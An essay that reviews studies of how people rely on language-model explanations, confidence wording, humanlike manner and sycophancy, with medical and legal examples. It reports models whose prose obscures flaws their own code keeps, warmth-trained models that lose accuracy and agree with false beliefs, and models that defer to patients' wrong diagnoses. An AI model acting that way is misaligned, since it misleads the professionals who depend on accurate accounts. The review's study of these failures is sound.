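In 2015 Caruana and colleagues described a real prediction system that had made this mistake. It had learned from hospital records that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate.

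In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested whether language models avoid this error when they write prediction code. The tasks concerned reports of child neglect, enrolment in a healthcare programme and job training. In each, the useful prediction was what would happen without the intervention, but the records reflected past decisions to intervene. The table shows the results for requests that described the data but didn't mention this problem. The newer models included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

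| Task | Older models: code predicts the right outcome | Newer models: code predicts the right outcome | Newer models: text acknowledges the flaw, code keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% | 57% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 2% | 40% |
| Employment | 20% | 78% | 14% |

The last column contains 167 answers. In 109 of them, the text stated outright that the code did not predict outcomes without the intervention, which would have warned a careful reader. In the other 58, the text mentioned the problem without making clear that the code still had it, so a reader could easily conclude that the model had solved it. In healthcare, a further 58 per cent of answers had the flaw in the code and did not acknowledge it in the text.

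The newer models wrote correct code in 448 of 450 answers when the request described in plain language how the intervention affects outcomes and how the predictions would be used. A few sentences can therefore prevent the problem, but only an analyst who already knows about it has a reason to write them. Even when Zhang and Coston told the newer models to use only cases without the intervention, just 21 per cent of the answers named any assumption that the method relies on, such as that visited and unvisited patients are similar.

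Readers might also look for modesty, assuming that careful analysts admit they could be wrong. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with 18 physicians and 17 psychologists. They all read fictional descriptions of people with conditions such as autism and ADHD, rated how well each person functioned, and decided whether the person needed long-term care or assistance, a question that disability boards in Poland have to answer. Neither the models nor the experts showed a significant relationship between their ratings and their decisions, although one would expect people with lower ratings to get support more often.

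The models scored 41 out of 45 on a questionnaire about willingness to admit error, compared with 29 for the experts. Higher scores were not associated with more consistent decisions in either group. This is weak evidence that modesty and consistency are unrelated, because there were only seven models and their scores were too similar to reveal a relationship easily. Still, the results show that a model can score far higher than specialists on a humility questionnaire without making more consistent decisions.

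The models also granted support about as often as the physicians and less often than the psychologists. Most of the models, like the physicians, took "basic life needs" to mean mainly eating, washing and moving about, while the psychologists included emotional and social needs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included communication in its definition but did not grant support more often. This resembles the gap Mancoridis and colleagues describe between defining a concept and using it.

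### Valid arguments and checked proofs

Human experts also give reasons that don't reflect their thinking. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave its position as the reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. The shoppers failed a test close to the hint test. Wodziński's experts would also have struggled to use their own ratings to explain their decisions.

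When a stated explanation may not reflect how a decision was reached, professions judge the stated argument. A judge may decide on instinct who should win and work out the reasons later, but an appeal court reviews whether those reasons support the ruling. A physician can treat a model's explanation in the same way. If the patient's calf is swollen and swelling makes a clot more likely, she has a reason to order a scan, however the model reached its answer. The explanation deserves as much weight as the parts of it she has checked.

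Independent checking goes furthest in mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra settled the nine conjectures with proofs that a computer could check. The checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps under fixed rules, so the result doesn't depend on whether the model's account of how it found the proof is faithful. A person mainly needs to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the original conjecture.

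A clinical or legal rationale can't be checked from the text alone, as a mathematical proof can. Its premises are claims about the world, so someone has to examine the patient or read the precedent. New information can also overturn a sound clinical or legal argument, though it can't invalidate a valid proof. For example, a diagnosis of muscle strain may be reasonable until the patient mentions the long flight he took last week. And no fixed rule determines how much weight a precedent or a symptom deserves, so two competent lawyers can accept the same facts and still disagree.

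Computer checking would not have caught the error in the hospital's analysis either. A program could confirm that the code correctly estimates the readmission rate in the records, just as it can confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement. But only someone who knows where the nurses went could tell that this is the wrong rate to estimate.

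## How explanations change the reader's judgement

A model's reasons for suspecting a blood clot help a physician judge whether the model is right only if they make her more willing to accept right answers than wrong ones. If they make every answer more convincing, she will accept more right answers and more mistakes, and whether her decisions improve will depend on how often the model is right. Researchers can separate these effects by comparing how often people accept right and wrong answers with and without an explanation.

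### Readers' confidence and the model's

Readers often have only the wording of an answer to judge how likely it is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well readers can judge this from the wording. Their 301 participants read questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model had computed for its answer, which participants did not see.

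In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's probability was higher for the right one 75 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Readers' estimates were higher for the right one only 59 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models' explanations therefore conveyed little of the information in their probabilities about which answers were doubtful.

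Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions, partly because the researchers included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models got only about half right, so a reader who expected their usual accuracy would have guessed too high. The choice of questions cannot explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the comparison of pairs is unaffected by overall confidence. Readers' lack of knowledge probably contributed. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. Specialists reading about their own field should do better.

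In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, they rated the right one more likely to be correct 54 per cent of the time with long explanations, and 57 per cent when they saw only the answer and a statement of confidence. Both figures are close to chance partly because the researchers had told the models how confident to sound, whatever the actual probability.

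In some cases the wording happened to match the model's probability, so that a doubtful answer came with "not sure". Readers' estimates in those cases were closer to the models' real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Developers could therefore narrow the gap between readers' estimates and real accuracy by fitting the wording to the probability, although this conclusion comes from re-sorting existing ratings, not from a test on new readers. This approach also requires accurate probabilities. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models' confidence still exceeds their accuracy on average, most of all on hard tasks. Wording that matched this confidence would make answers on the hardest tasks sound too certain.

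### Explanations that persuade

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured what people did with an explanation as well as how confident they felt. In the study, 308 people answered hard two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. The answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. The table's last column is a calculation of how often people would have been right if they had responded the same way to a model that was right 90 per cent of the time.

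| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | People right, model 50% accurate | People right, model 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74% |

When answers came without explanations, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions with surprising answers. Explanations raised acceptance of both by amounts that did not reliably differ. With a model that was right half the time, this improved people's accuracy little. With a model that was right nine times in ten, it would have raised their accuracy by about nine percentage points, because most of the extra answers they accepted would have been right. All four figures in the last column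 are still well below the 90 per cent that people would have reached by accepting every answer, so the larger problem with such a model would be underreliance.

Explanations do not always bring even this benefit. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70 per cent of the time, and learned the true answer after each decision. Some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

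The researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance and lower accuracy. Accuracy did not reliably change, and only the neutral explanations significantly increased reliance compared with the prediction alone. Reliance tapered off when the explanations became extreme, perhaps because exaggeration put people off. Agreeing more often with a model that is right 70 per cent of the time should raise accuracy unless much of the extra agreement falls on the model's mistakes, and an exploratory analysis suggested that it did.

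Palod and colleagues compared more kinds of explanation, with 25 people in each of five groups. The participants, who had finished high school, judged answers to difficult problems from Indian engineering entrance exams. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. One group saw the full reasoning trace from the model DeepSeek R1, and another saw a summary of it. A third group saw an argument for the answer written by a second model, and a fourth saw that model's arguments for and against the answer.

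| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, reasoning traces and explanations written afterwards make people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it is right. The figures for one-sided arguments fit this description, but those for traces do not, because people who saw the trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. Each figure comes from about 100 judgements, so chance could easily produce a difference of seven points. The rise of almost 15 points in right answers accepted with the trace is less likely to be due to chance.

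Participants were poor judges of what helped them. In 83.0 per cent of cases, they said one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written these arguments afterwards. They said the same of the trace in 56.5 per cent of cases. Participants accepted 86.7 per cent of answers when they rated the trace as helpful and 35.6 per cent when they rated it as unhelpful, but they judged more answers correctly when they rated it as unhelpful (66.7 per cent, compared with 55.8 per cent). Some may have rated a trace as helpful because they had already decided to accept the answer, so finding it helpful may not have caused their errors.

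### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 101 radiologists in the United States with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan, making 2,020 assessments in all. One group worked without a model. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis. The table gives a range where the figure depended on whether the explanation was also correct.

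| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over no model | Right diagnoses accepted | Wrong diagnoses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's mistakes, and radiologists who saw it accepted far fewer wrong diagnoses than those who saw a list. But they accepted about as many as those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Their 7.2-point advantage over that group therefore came mainly from GPT-4's correct diagnoses, which were more frequent when it reasoned step by step. One extra correct diagnosis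 in 20 cases could raise the radiologists' score by up to about 4.5 points if nine in ten accepted it.

The researchers also ran a comparison limited to cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared in these cases. Radiologists who saw it were right 94.0 per cent of the time, compared with 95.8 per cent for those who saw a list. Spitzer and colleagues object that this comparison drops the cases where the model's help mattered most, and when they adjusted for the correctness of GPT-4's output across all cases, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage. A hospital has good reason to ask a model for such reasoning, since both the model and the doctors did better with it, but there is much less evidence that reading the reasoning improved the doctors' judgement.

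The figures for lists probably overstate how much the lists misled radiologists. They include radiologists who would have made the same mistake unaided, and the seven cases in which the first diagnosis was wrong were not the same set as the four or five wrong cases in the other formats. But the difference is very large, and length does not explain it, because the lists averaged 209 words and the step-by-step reasoning 189. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses it leaves out. This can only be part of the reason, because in three of the seven cases the right diagnosis was lower on the list, and some doctors may have trusted the ranking.

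### Whether readers can check the steps

Reasoning may help people who can find the step that goes wrong, which would reconcile these results. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted single errors in GPT-5's solutions to short problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge, and asked 50 people recruited in university classes to find the faulty step. In plain step-by-step text, participants located 95.5 per cent of the errors and reported an error in 7.7 per cent of sound solutions. When the text set out a plan and then carried it out, they located 57.1 per cent of the errors and reported one in 19.2 per cent of sound solutions. Yet slightly more participants preferred the planned version (26 per cent against 22).

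Each participant judged each format only once, so every percentage comes from a few dozen judgements at most. Checking was also easy, because the solutions averaged fewer than four steps and participants knew they were looking for errors. A real reasoning trace can run to thousands of words. People interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found long traces repetitive and poorly structured, and lost track of the reasoning when the model corrected itself or jumped ahead. They resorted to web searches and their own knowledge.

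Being able to check each step cannot be the only reason the trace helped, however. Palod and colleagues asked participants how well they knew each problem. On problems they said they couldn't solve, participants judged 58.9 per cent of answers correctly with the trace and 46.7 per cent without any explanation. They probably didn't rework the physics, but they may have noticed hesitation or contradictions in the trace.

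In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. People still accepted 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 per cent of those with consistent ones. Because only three explanations were contradictory, differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

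In the tasks that Marusich and colleagues used, an explanation could be accurate even when the prediction was wrong. A model might predict that a student will pass because he is healthy, studies hard and has educated parents. All of this can be true and the student can still fail, so careful reading of the explanation will not expose the error. Many professional predictions have the same problem. When a model explains why a patient is unlikely to return to hospital, the physician can confirm each fact and still not know whether the prediction is right. She would learn more from the model's record on similar patients.

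### Evidence beside the answer

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to sources were the only addition that both raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. They had this effect even though people opened a link in only about a quarter of cases, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link reached the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had links but did not open them. Some of this difference may be because more careful people are more likely to click.

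Links can also reassure people who don't open them. When Theta's answer was wrong and had no explanation, adding links raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. All the links in the experiment were real and relevant, but users can't assume this of every link they're given. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) summarises earlier findings that people tend to trust output with references even when the references are fabricated or irrelevant. The invented citations in *Mata* could reassure a lawyer as long as he didn't look them up.

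Putting the evidence on the same screen as an AI system's verdict makes people more likely to read it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess a system's verdicts on eight claims, four of which it had judged wrongly. Participants could open two evidence documents beside each verdict, and 64 per cent opened both for every claim. One group saw only the verdict and the system's stated certainty. A second group also saw an explanation of how the documents supported the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of what in the documents made the system more or less certain.

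Participants accepted wrong verdicts 35.5 per cent of the time without an explanation, 39.5 per cent with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1 per cent with an explanation of the uncertainty. These differences were not statistically significant, and Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations tied to evidence may avoid the overreliance seen in earlier studies. The experiment included too few judgements to settle this. Explanations of the verdict could have raised acceptance of wrong verdicts by as much as 12 percentage points without the researchers detecting it. Because every group had the documents, the experiment could not measure how much they helped. Participants could also choose "do more research" without penalty, which made it easier for them to reject an answer than it is for a physician with patients waiting.

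Explanations reduced how much people read. Without one, 83 per cent of participants opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those who had one. Reading less saves time if the explanation quotes the passages that matter, but it is risky if the explanation quotes selectively, because a reader who stops at the quoted sentence will miss any change of meaning in the next one.

### Arguments for and against

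An explanation that includes the case against an answer partly protects the reader from selective quotation. In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw arguments on both sides accepted wrong answers 11.1 points less often than people who saw only the case for the answer, but they also accepted right answers 6.3 points less often. Warren and colleagues tested similar explanations of uncertainty, which pointed to passages that conflicted with the verdict as well as passages that agreed with it. Compared with explanations of the verdict, these lowered acceptance of wrong verdicts by 7.4 points and of right verdicts by 4.7.

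In both experiments, the opposing case made people more sceptical in general, and somewhat more sceptical of wrong answers than of right ones. Neither experiment was large enough to rule out chance, but a real effect is more likely because both found the same pattern.

Whether showing both sides helps depends on how accurate the model is and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 answers. Based on the figures from Palod and colleagues, showing both sides would lead people to accept 11 fewer wrong answers and reject 57 more right ones. That would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more than about five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The figures from Warren and colleagues put this threshold at nearly six times.

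Whether the physician should ask for the case against the model's answer depends on what the answer is. If the answer is that the patient has only strained a muscle, accepting it when it is wrong could kill him, so she has good reason to ask. If the answer is a clot, the dangerous mistake is to reject it when it is right, and a persuasive argument against it could lead her to send him home.

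## How humanlike wording and manner affect reliance

A model can report a suspected blood clot as "I'm worried about this patient's leg" or as "leg swelling makes a clot more likely". The first version contains humanlike cues, which include "I", warmth and claimed feelings. Critics propose that these cues make the system seem like a person, which leads physicians to credit it with understanding, concern for the patient or responsibility for the answer, and so to check its answers less. Each step needs its own evidence, because a chatbot could seem human without anyone treating its advice differently.

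### From cue to trust

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn et al., 2024) tested two humanlike cues, a voice and the word "I", on 2,165 American adults. Participants asked a simulated model 20 set questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone got the same answers, either as text alone or as text with a computer-generated voice. The answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

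The voice made the system seem more human and raised people's ratings of how accurate the answers were. The word "I" had neither effect overall. It raised accuracy ratings for answers about medication but lowered them for answers about careers, and a general tendency to believe humanlike systems would not explain that difference. Neither cue changed how trustworthy people found the system as a whole, or had an overall effect on whether they said they would check its answers elsewhere. The test of "I" was weak, because people may have stopped noticing an opening phrase they had read many times. Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested the same cues with 1,530 adults in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* and again found that speech raised perceived accuracy. People aged 18 to 26 gave the system lower ratings than older generations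 did, but the effect of speech did not differ by generation.

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, studied 1,256 people who asked a chatbot how to invest their savings. Its eight versions combined a human photograph or a picture of a computer, the name David or a bot number, and a friendly or mechanical style. Style had the largest effect on how human the chatbot seemed, and the name had none. On a seven-point scale of humanlikeness, the fully human version scored 0.57 points higher than the fully mechanical one, but trust did not reliably differ between the versions. Still, people who found the chatbot more human trusted it more. Humanlikeness may have caused that trust, or people who liked the chatbot may have rated it highly on everything.

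Even if the whole relationship is causal, the design had little effect. Each extra point of humanlikeness was associated with about 0.21 points more trust in the chatbot's competence, and each point of that trust with about 0.35 points less perceived risk in the investment. On that assumption, the fully human design would raise trust by 0.12 points and, through trust, lower perceived risk by 0.04. With about 157 people per version, an effect on trust that small could easily have gone undetected. The risk estimate covers only the link through trust, and people who found the chatbot more human rated its recommendation as slightly riskier overall. The link between humanlikeness and trust was weaker among people who said they knew more about finance, though they were not necessarily experts.

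*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) examined separately the kinds of manner that these designs combine. The 115 participants, mostly young adults, had more than 2,000 exchanges with Google's Gemini 2.0, which the researchers instructed to vary either its warmth and competence or its cognitive empathy (recognising what someone feels) and affective empathy (appearing to share the feeling). The table shows how much ratings, on seven-point scales, changed between the lowest and highest level of each trait.

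| Trait | Humanlikeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No significant effect | +2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No significant effect |

Competence had by far the largest effect on trust, as it should. Warmth also raised trust, although it is not evidence that an answer is right. Competence raised trust without making the model seem more human, so people can trust a system without seeing it as a person.

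None of these experiments recruited specialists to decide cases in their own field, and all of them recorded ratings, which are a poor guide to what people do with an answer. The evidence on professionals is mostly anecdotal. Ball (2026), in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, describes how Reuters and other outlets reported an apology from xAI's chatbot Grok for generating abusive images as if it were a company statement. xAI had made no such statement, and Grok had apologized because a user asked it to. In a copyright suit against Google, lawyers wrote that Gemini had "confirmed" that a novel was in its training data, although a model generally has no record of that data to consult. Their firm replied that the complaint also relied on passages Gemini had reproduced word for word. Schwartz made a similar mistake when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. These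 cases show that professionals sometimes treat a model's output as testimony, but they do not show that humanlike wording was the cause, since a journalist expecting a company statement might have been fooled by an impersonal one too.

### Doubt in the first person

Some humanlike wording makes people more careful. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and showed some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included first-person doubt, as in the title, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance, so the study doesn't prove that the first person works better. But the result counts against the idea that using "I" always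 increases reliance.

Hedges improve decisions only if they appear mainly on wrong answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers first hedged only the wrong contributions of an AI partner in a shared task. People's acceptance of those contributions fell from 59 to 34 per cent, while their acceptance of correct ones barely changed. When the researchers used the system's own uncertainty to place the hedges, 13 of the 42 hedges fell on correct contributions, and acceptance of these dropped from 87 to 49 per cent. Acceptance of the hedged errors fell only from 57 to 41 per cent, which was not a statistically significant change.

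By default, models also place hedges badly. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones. The paper's figures imply that about 44 of every 100 answers were wrong. A reader who rejected every hedged answer would avoid 11 of those errors and lose 6 right answers, but would still face 33 unhedged errors. When a question left out necessary context and the models answered anyway, they mentioned the gap or stated an assumption only 5.7 per cent of the time. A physician who forgot to mention a patient's long flight therefore could not count on the model to point out the omission.

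### Warmth that changes the answer

The studies so far varied the manner and kept the answers the same, but training a model to sound different can also change its answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their meaning. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

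The original models had error rates of 4 to 35 per cent, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and by 8.6 on medical exam questions. The abstract gives a higher figure, a rise of 10 to 30 points. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 when the user stated a false belief. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the research, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives the example of asking whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response".

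To check whether any retraining would have done the same damage, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a blunt, neutral style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. The warm models still did about as well as the originals on most standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a hospital that checked only those scores could miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, also lowered accuracy, though less consistently.

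Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned this from human conversation, where people often soften the truth to be kind. They don't claim that every way of making a model warm has this effect, and companies may train their models more carefully than they did. The models they studied are also now old. Although physicians are unlikely to tell a model that they feel sad, they often tell it what they suspect.

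### Getting one's own view back

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to put agreeing with or flattering the user ahead of accuracy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured it in personal advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Eleven models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the tests ran from March to August 2025, according to the 2025 version of the paper.

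In one experiment, 800 people discussed a dispute from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. Those whose behaviour it treated as justified rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and were more likely to want to use it again. The experiment had no neutral model for comparison, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from approval and how much from disapproval.

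Another experiment in the paper varied style separately from content. The 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either backed them or did not, written in either a warm, humanlike style or a neutral, machine-like one. Whether the reply backed them affected how right they felt, but its style had no significant effect. This tests style more directly than the trust ratings do, because it measured what people concluded. It suggests that a sycophantic model could mislead a user just as much if it sounded like a machine.

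Research on sycophancy in medicine has mostly tested models' answers without measuring what doctors do with them. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, simulated patients insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns. When the wrong diagnosis resembled the right one, models adopted it as their leading diagnosis 32.1 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in only 15.7 per cent of these conversations, but it changed its leading diagnosis, whether to the patient's suggestion or another, in 41.5 per cent of them. A physician's mistaken suspicion is likely to be plausible, and a model might defer to a physician more than to a patient, but no experiment with clinicians or lawyers appears to have measured this.

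Suppose a physician thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that her patient has strained a muscle and a 30 per cent chance that he has a clot. If she asks without stating her view, the model answers "strain" for 90 per cent of patients with a strain and 20 per cent of those with a clot. After that answer, the chance of a clot is about 9 per cent:

(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.087

Suppose she mentions suspecting a strain, and the model switches to her view in 32 per cent of the cases where it would have answered "clot". It now answers "strain" for about 93 per cent of patients with a strain and 46 per cent of those with a clot. When it answers "strain", the chance of a clot is therefore about 17 per cent. If she treats the model's agreement as independent of her own view, she will think the risk is half that. Under the earlier referral threshold of 9.1 per cent, she would then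 send home a patient she should refer.

If the model still answers "clot" after the doctor has stated her view, that answer is as strong a warning as it would have been if she hadn't. But the model will give it for only 54 of every 100 patients with a clot, instead of 80. She can avoid this problem by giving the model her findings and asking for a diagnosis before she mentions her own. Similarly, a lawyer can describe the facts and ask how a court would rule, which gives the model less of a cue to agree with him than asking it to argue his side, as Schwartz did with ChatGPT.

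### "Colleague" and "second opinion"

The label a hospital or software company gives a model can also make it seem like a person. No experiment appears to have compared labels such as "colleague", "second opinion" and "software". In the nearest test, Cheng and colleagues told 801 people that a reply came from either a person or an AI system, although an AI system had written every reply. People trusted the reply more and rated it more highly when they thought a person had written it, but the label did not significantly change how much agreement swayed them. In the earlier experiment with physicians, incorrect advice did similar harm whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. Labels may therefore affect people's opinion of a source more than their use of its advice.

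The phrase "second opinion" could also wrongly imply that the model judged the case independently, unless the software had given it only the examination findings and test results.

### Developers' rules

Developers once had rules against some humanlike behaviour in their systems. *Believing Anthropomorphism* notes that Apple's guidance for its voice assistant Siri included "Avoid using personal pronouns". *Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) quotes rules that Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind wrote in 2022 to stop a chatbot from building a relationship with the user or claiming to have feelings, opinions or a life history.

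More recent guidelines allow warmth but try to limit agreement. Under OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec, its rules for model behavior, models should be empathetic and engaging, but they should not change their position solely to agree with the user or let the facts in an answer depend on how the user phrases the question. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2026) quotes a similar principle from Anthropic's 2024 description of its models' character, that the model should tell people the truth even when they want to hear something else. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance against encouraging emotional reliance, which is more relevant to lonely users than to lawyers who stop reading the cases a model cites.

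These rules describe how developers want their models to behave, but the models do not always follow them. Less than three months after OpenAI published the February rules, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the update had made the model too agreeable. The diagnostic tests show that newer models still defer to patients' mistaken beliefs.

### The case for humanlike design

*Humanizing Machines* (Xiao, Ng and colleagues, 2025) argues that research has focused too much on the risks of humanlike cues. People already know how to hold a conversation, so a conversational system takes less effort to use and can, for example, make legal reasoning accessible to people without training. A junior doctor might also ask a chatbot a basic question that she would be embarrassed to ask a consultant. But she may be willing to ask partly because the chatbot isn't a person. Ibrahim and Cheng cite research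 in which users liked that a model would not judge them.

Xiao and colleagues propose that designers match the strength of a system's humanlike cues to its competence. This would be hard to do for a language model because its accuracy is so uneven. A voice that suits the model's performance on common illnesses will sound just as assured when the illness is rare.

Other researchers want models to sound less human. *Dehumanizing Machines* lists possible changes, drawn from earlier research and from the edits of 350 people who rewrote chatbot replies to make them less humanlike. The changes include removing "I", stating that the system is not human, and avoiding claims of feeling or physical experience. Of 11 earlier papers that proposed changes to a system's output, only five tested whether the changes made the system seem less human. Making a chatbot seem less human would not necessarily make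 people rely on it more appropriately.

Removing every "I" would also remove "I'm not sure", the wording that made people more careful in the experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues. A developer could remove claims of worry or care and keep expressions of doubt, preferably with the reason. The physician can act on "I'm not sure, because there is no scan" but not on "I'm worried about him".

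## Where broad knowledge lets models outperform experts

For some predictions, tools much simpler than a language model have outperformed specialists for decades. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions, such as which prisoners would reoffend, with those of simple formulas. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. In 2000 Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians were substantially more accurate in 6 to 16 per cent.

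### Why formulas beat clinicians

A typical formula multiplies each of a few facts about a case, such as age or a test score, by a weight and adds the results. Researchers choose the weights that best predicted past outcomes, so the formula also accounts for how common the outcome is, known as the base rate. People often neglect base rates and forget that most warnings of a rare disease can be false.

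Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that even formulas that gave every fact equal weight could beat experts, provided that someone who knew the subject had picked the facts and knew whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. The experts knew which facts to look for, but they combined them differently from one case to the next.

Suppose a psychologist's ratings have a correlation of 0.40 with what later happens to her patients, and of 0.64 with her own ratings when she reads the same files again. If the differences between her two readings are random, a formula that reproduced her average judgement would have a correlation with the outcome of

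0.40 ÷ √0.64 = 0.50

In 1970 Lewis Goldberg found that formulas built from psychologists' own diagnoses were usually more accurate than the psychologists, even though the formulas contained no knowledge that the psychologists lacked.

### What a language model adds and lacks

A formula can be used for only one question, and only after someone has turned the case into numbers. A language model can work from a physician's notes as written, and its training text covers every specialty. A Dutch family doctor interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* described a very ill woman of 60 whose condition they could not explain. A model suggested a rare disease, which turned out to be the correct diagnosis. No family doctor can keep every rare disease in mind, although one success is little evidence of how often a model will suggest the right one.

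Models also don't get tired. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study in which judges granted parole less often as a session went on, and more often again after a meal break. Critics object that the order of the cases was not random, so fatigue may explain less of the pattern than it seems to.

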